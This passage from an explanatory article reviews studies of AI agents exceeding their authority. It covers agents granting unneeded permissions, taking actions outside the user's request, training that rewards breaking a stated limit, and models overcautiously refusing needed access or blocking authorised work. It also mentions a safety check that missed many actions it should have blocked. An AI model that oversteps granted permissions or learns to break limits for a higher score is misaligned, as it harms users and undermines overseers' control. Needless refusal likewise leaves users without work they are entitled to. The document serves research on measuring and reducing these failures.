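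Telling agents to check whether the task required the permission helped some models more than others. Gemini's unnecessary grants fell from 69.2 to 22.7 percent, and it still accepted 94 percent of the necessary ones. GPT-5's unnecessary grants fell to 2.6 percent, but its necessary grants fell by about half, to 34.9 percent. An agent that refuses access it needs will get stuck, and its user may then grant too much by hand.

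### How training could produce this

Reinforcement learning rewards the attempts that score highest. If the score measures only finished work, an attempt that breaks a rule and gets more done will score higher than one that follows the rule. This can happen even if nobody intends it and the model has no aim beyond a high score.

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, tested the idea on a small model with 4 billion parameters. In one task, the agent had jobs to complete and a limit, stated in its instructions, on requests to an outside service. It could do the minimum within the limit, but exceeding the limit let it do more work and score higher.

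| | Before training | Trained on work alone | Trained on work, with a penalty for violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that broke the limit | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Work done under the limit, out of 1 | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done with a larger allowance, out of 1 | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

Under the tight limit, the model trained on work alone did about a third more than the model trained with a penalty. The extra work was real, so a customer who compared only output would choose the agent that broke the rules. Training could still improve both work and obedience compared with the original model, provided the penalty was large enough. If the best rule-breaking attempt scores *V*ₛ and the best permitted one *V*꜀, the penalty *λ* must satisfy

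*λ > V*ₛ *− V*꜀

for obedience to earn the higher reward. A few bad incentives can also be enough to spoil the training. In another run, Shen rewarded violations in only a quarter of the training tasks, and by the end the model was breaking the limit for a higher score in 97.9 percent of test attempts.

These results show that rewarding a model only for its work can teach it to ignore a stated limit. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded tampering, so such rewards also occur at a large laboratory. They are a plausible explanation for the commercial models' behaviour in the other experiments, but this is an inference. Shen designed the tasks so that violations would be rewarded, and did not test larger models. Commercial models may also have learned from people who click "Allow" without reading. Or they may misread vague requests or fail to recognise that a tool is broad, and the benchmarks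 don't separate these causes.

General safety training may not reduce over-privileged choices. Yang and colleagues tested a model trained to refuse harmful requests. Its score for harmful behaviour had fallen from 41.9 to 6.7 percent, but its rate of over-privileged choices had risen from 50.4 to 60.7 percent. Training aimed specifically at over-privileged choices worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9 to 27.0 percent.

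In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) rewarded another small model for staying within the permissions each task required. The share of runs with excess authority fell from 4.56 to 0.79 percent, and the model also completed more tasks. These figures come from the best of three training runs, on tests the researchers built themselves. Tu and Tu recommend using such training alongside permission checks and sandboxes. They also cite an outside test of one such check, Claude Code's auto mode, which missed up to 81 percent of the actions it should have blocked, compared with 17 percent in Anthropic's own test.

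### What the rates mean for everyday use

The headline rates differ partly because the researchers counted different things.

| Experiment | What counted as going too far | Range of rates |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Using a broad tool while a sufficient narrow one was untried | About 3% to 64.9% |
| Li and colleagues | Choosing any tool outside the smallest sufficient set, or giving no usable answer | 45.2% to 66.6% |
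| Qu and colleagues | Taking an action on a preset list of forbidden ones | 0.2% to 27.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Taking an action listed as outside the user's request | 10.5% to 26.6% |
| *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* | Granting an app a permission that the task did not need | 25.6% to 69.2% |

The researchers chose scenarios that tempt agents, so none of these figures is a rate for ordinary work. Qu and colleagues kept a scenario only if a scripted reckless agent would break more rules in it than a scripted careful one. This is a good way to compare agents, but it leaves out the many tasks with nothing to get wrong. *SNARE* (2026) went further and searched for scenarios likely to make agents overstep. Its rate over 10,000 runs was 19.51 percent, nearly the same as AuthorizationBench's, but the similarity means little because both rates depend on how the researchers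 chose their scenarios.

If one in twenty of a firm's tasks resembled those in AuthorizationBench, and its agents never overstepped in the rest, about 1 percent of its tasks would involve an unauthorised action. That is roughly two of the 200 bugs the ferry firm's manager wanted to clear. Nobody has measured what share of tasks at real firms resemble those in the benchmark, so the true figure could be much lower or higher.

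People also disagree about what a user has authorised. When two people independently reviewed 50 runs for Qu and colleagues, one judged 15 out of scope and the other 19, while the automatic scoring had flagged 25. In AuthorizationBench, an AI agent asked to send a booking agent the dates of some performances also sent the venues and cities. A human reviewer considered this unauthorised, but the model that scored the runs didn't flag it. Over a third of the runs with unauthorised actions came from tasks where the action would do no direct harm. Users may still object to such actions, even though these aren't accidents like the loss of a database.

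Some evidence suggests better behaviour. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports a small trial of coding agents with a written rules file, in which no agent crossed a boundary in two of the test conditions. But each condition had only 15 runs per set of tasks, and 15 clean runs are consistent with a true crossing rate of up to about 20 percent. Agents can also be too cautious. *DelegationBench* cites work in which models that judged proposed actions wrongly blocked authorised work far more often than they allowed unsafe work.

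Field data avoid artificial scenarios. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real developers' sessions with coding agents, agents wrote more than 99 percent of the committed code in 41 percent of cases. But logs of what an agent did often don't show what its user would have allowed. Anthropic had a model judge this for real Claude Code sessions, but only those its safety systems had already flagged.

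Real users can interrupt an agent, and many products have checks that the experiments turned off, so everyday rates may be lower than those in the table. But Zhang and colleagues limited each run to about five minutes and 35 turns, and an agent that works all night has more chances to run into a failed tool and look for a stronger one. Estimating the everyday rate credibly would require a random sample of ordinary sessions, including overnight ones, with users reviewing the logs afterwards and marking every action they had not wanted.
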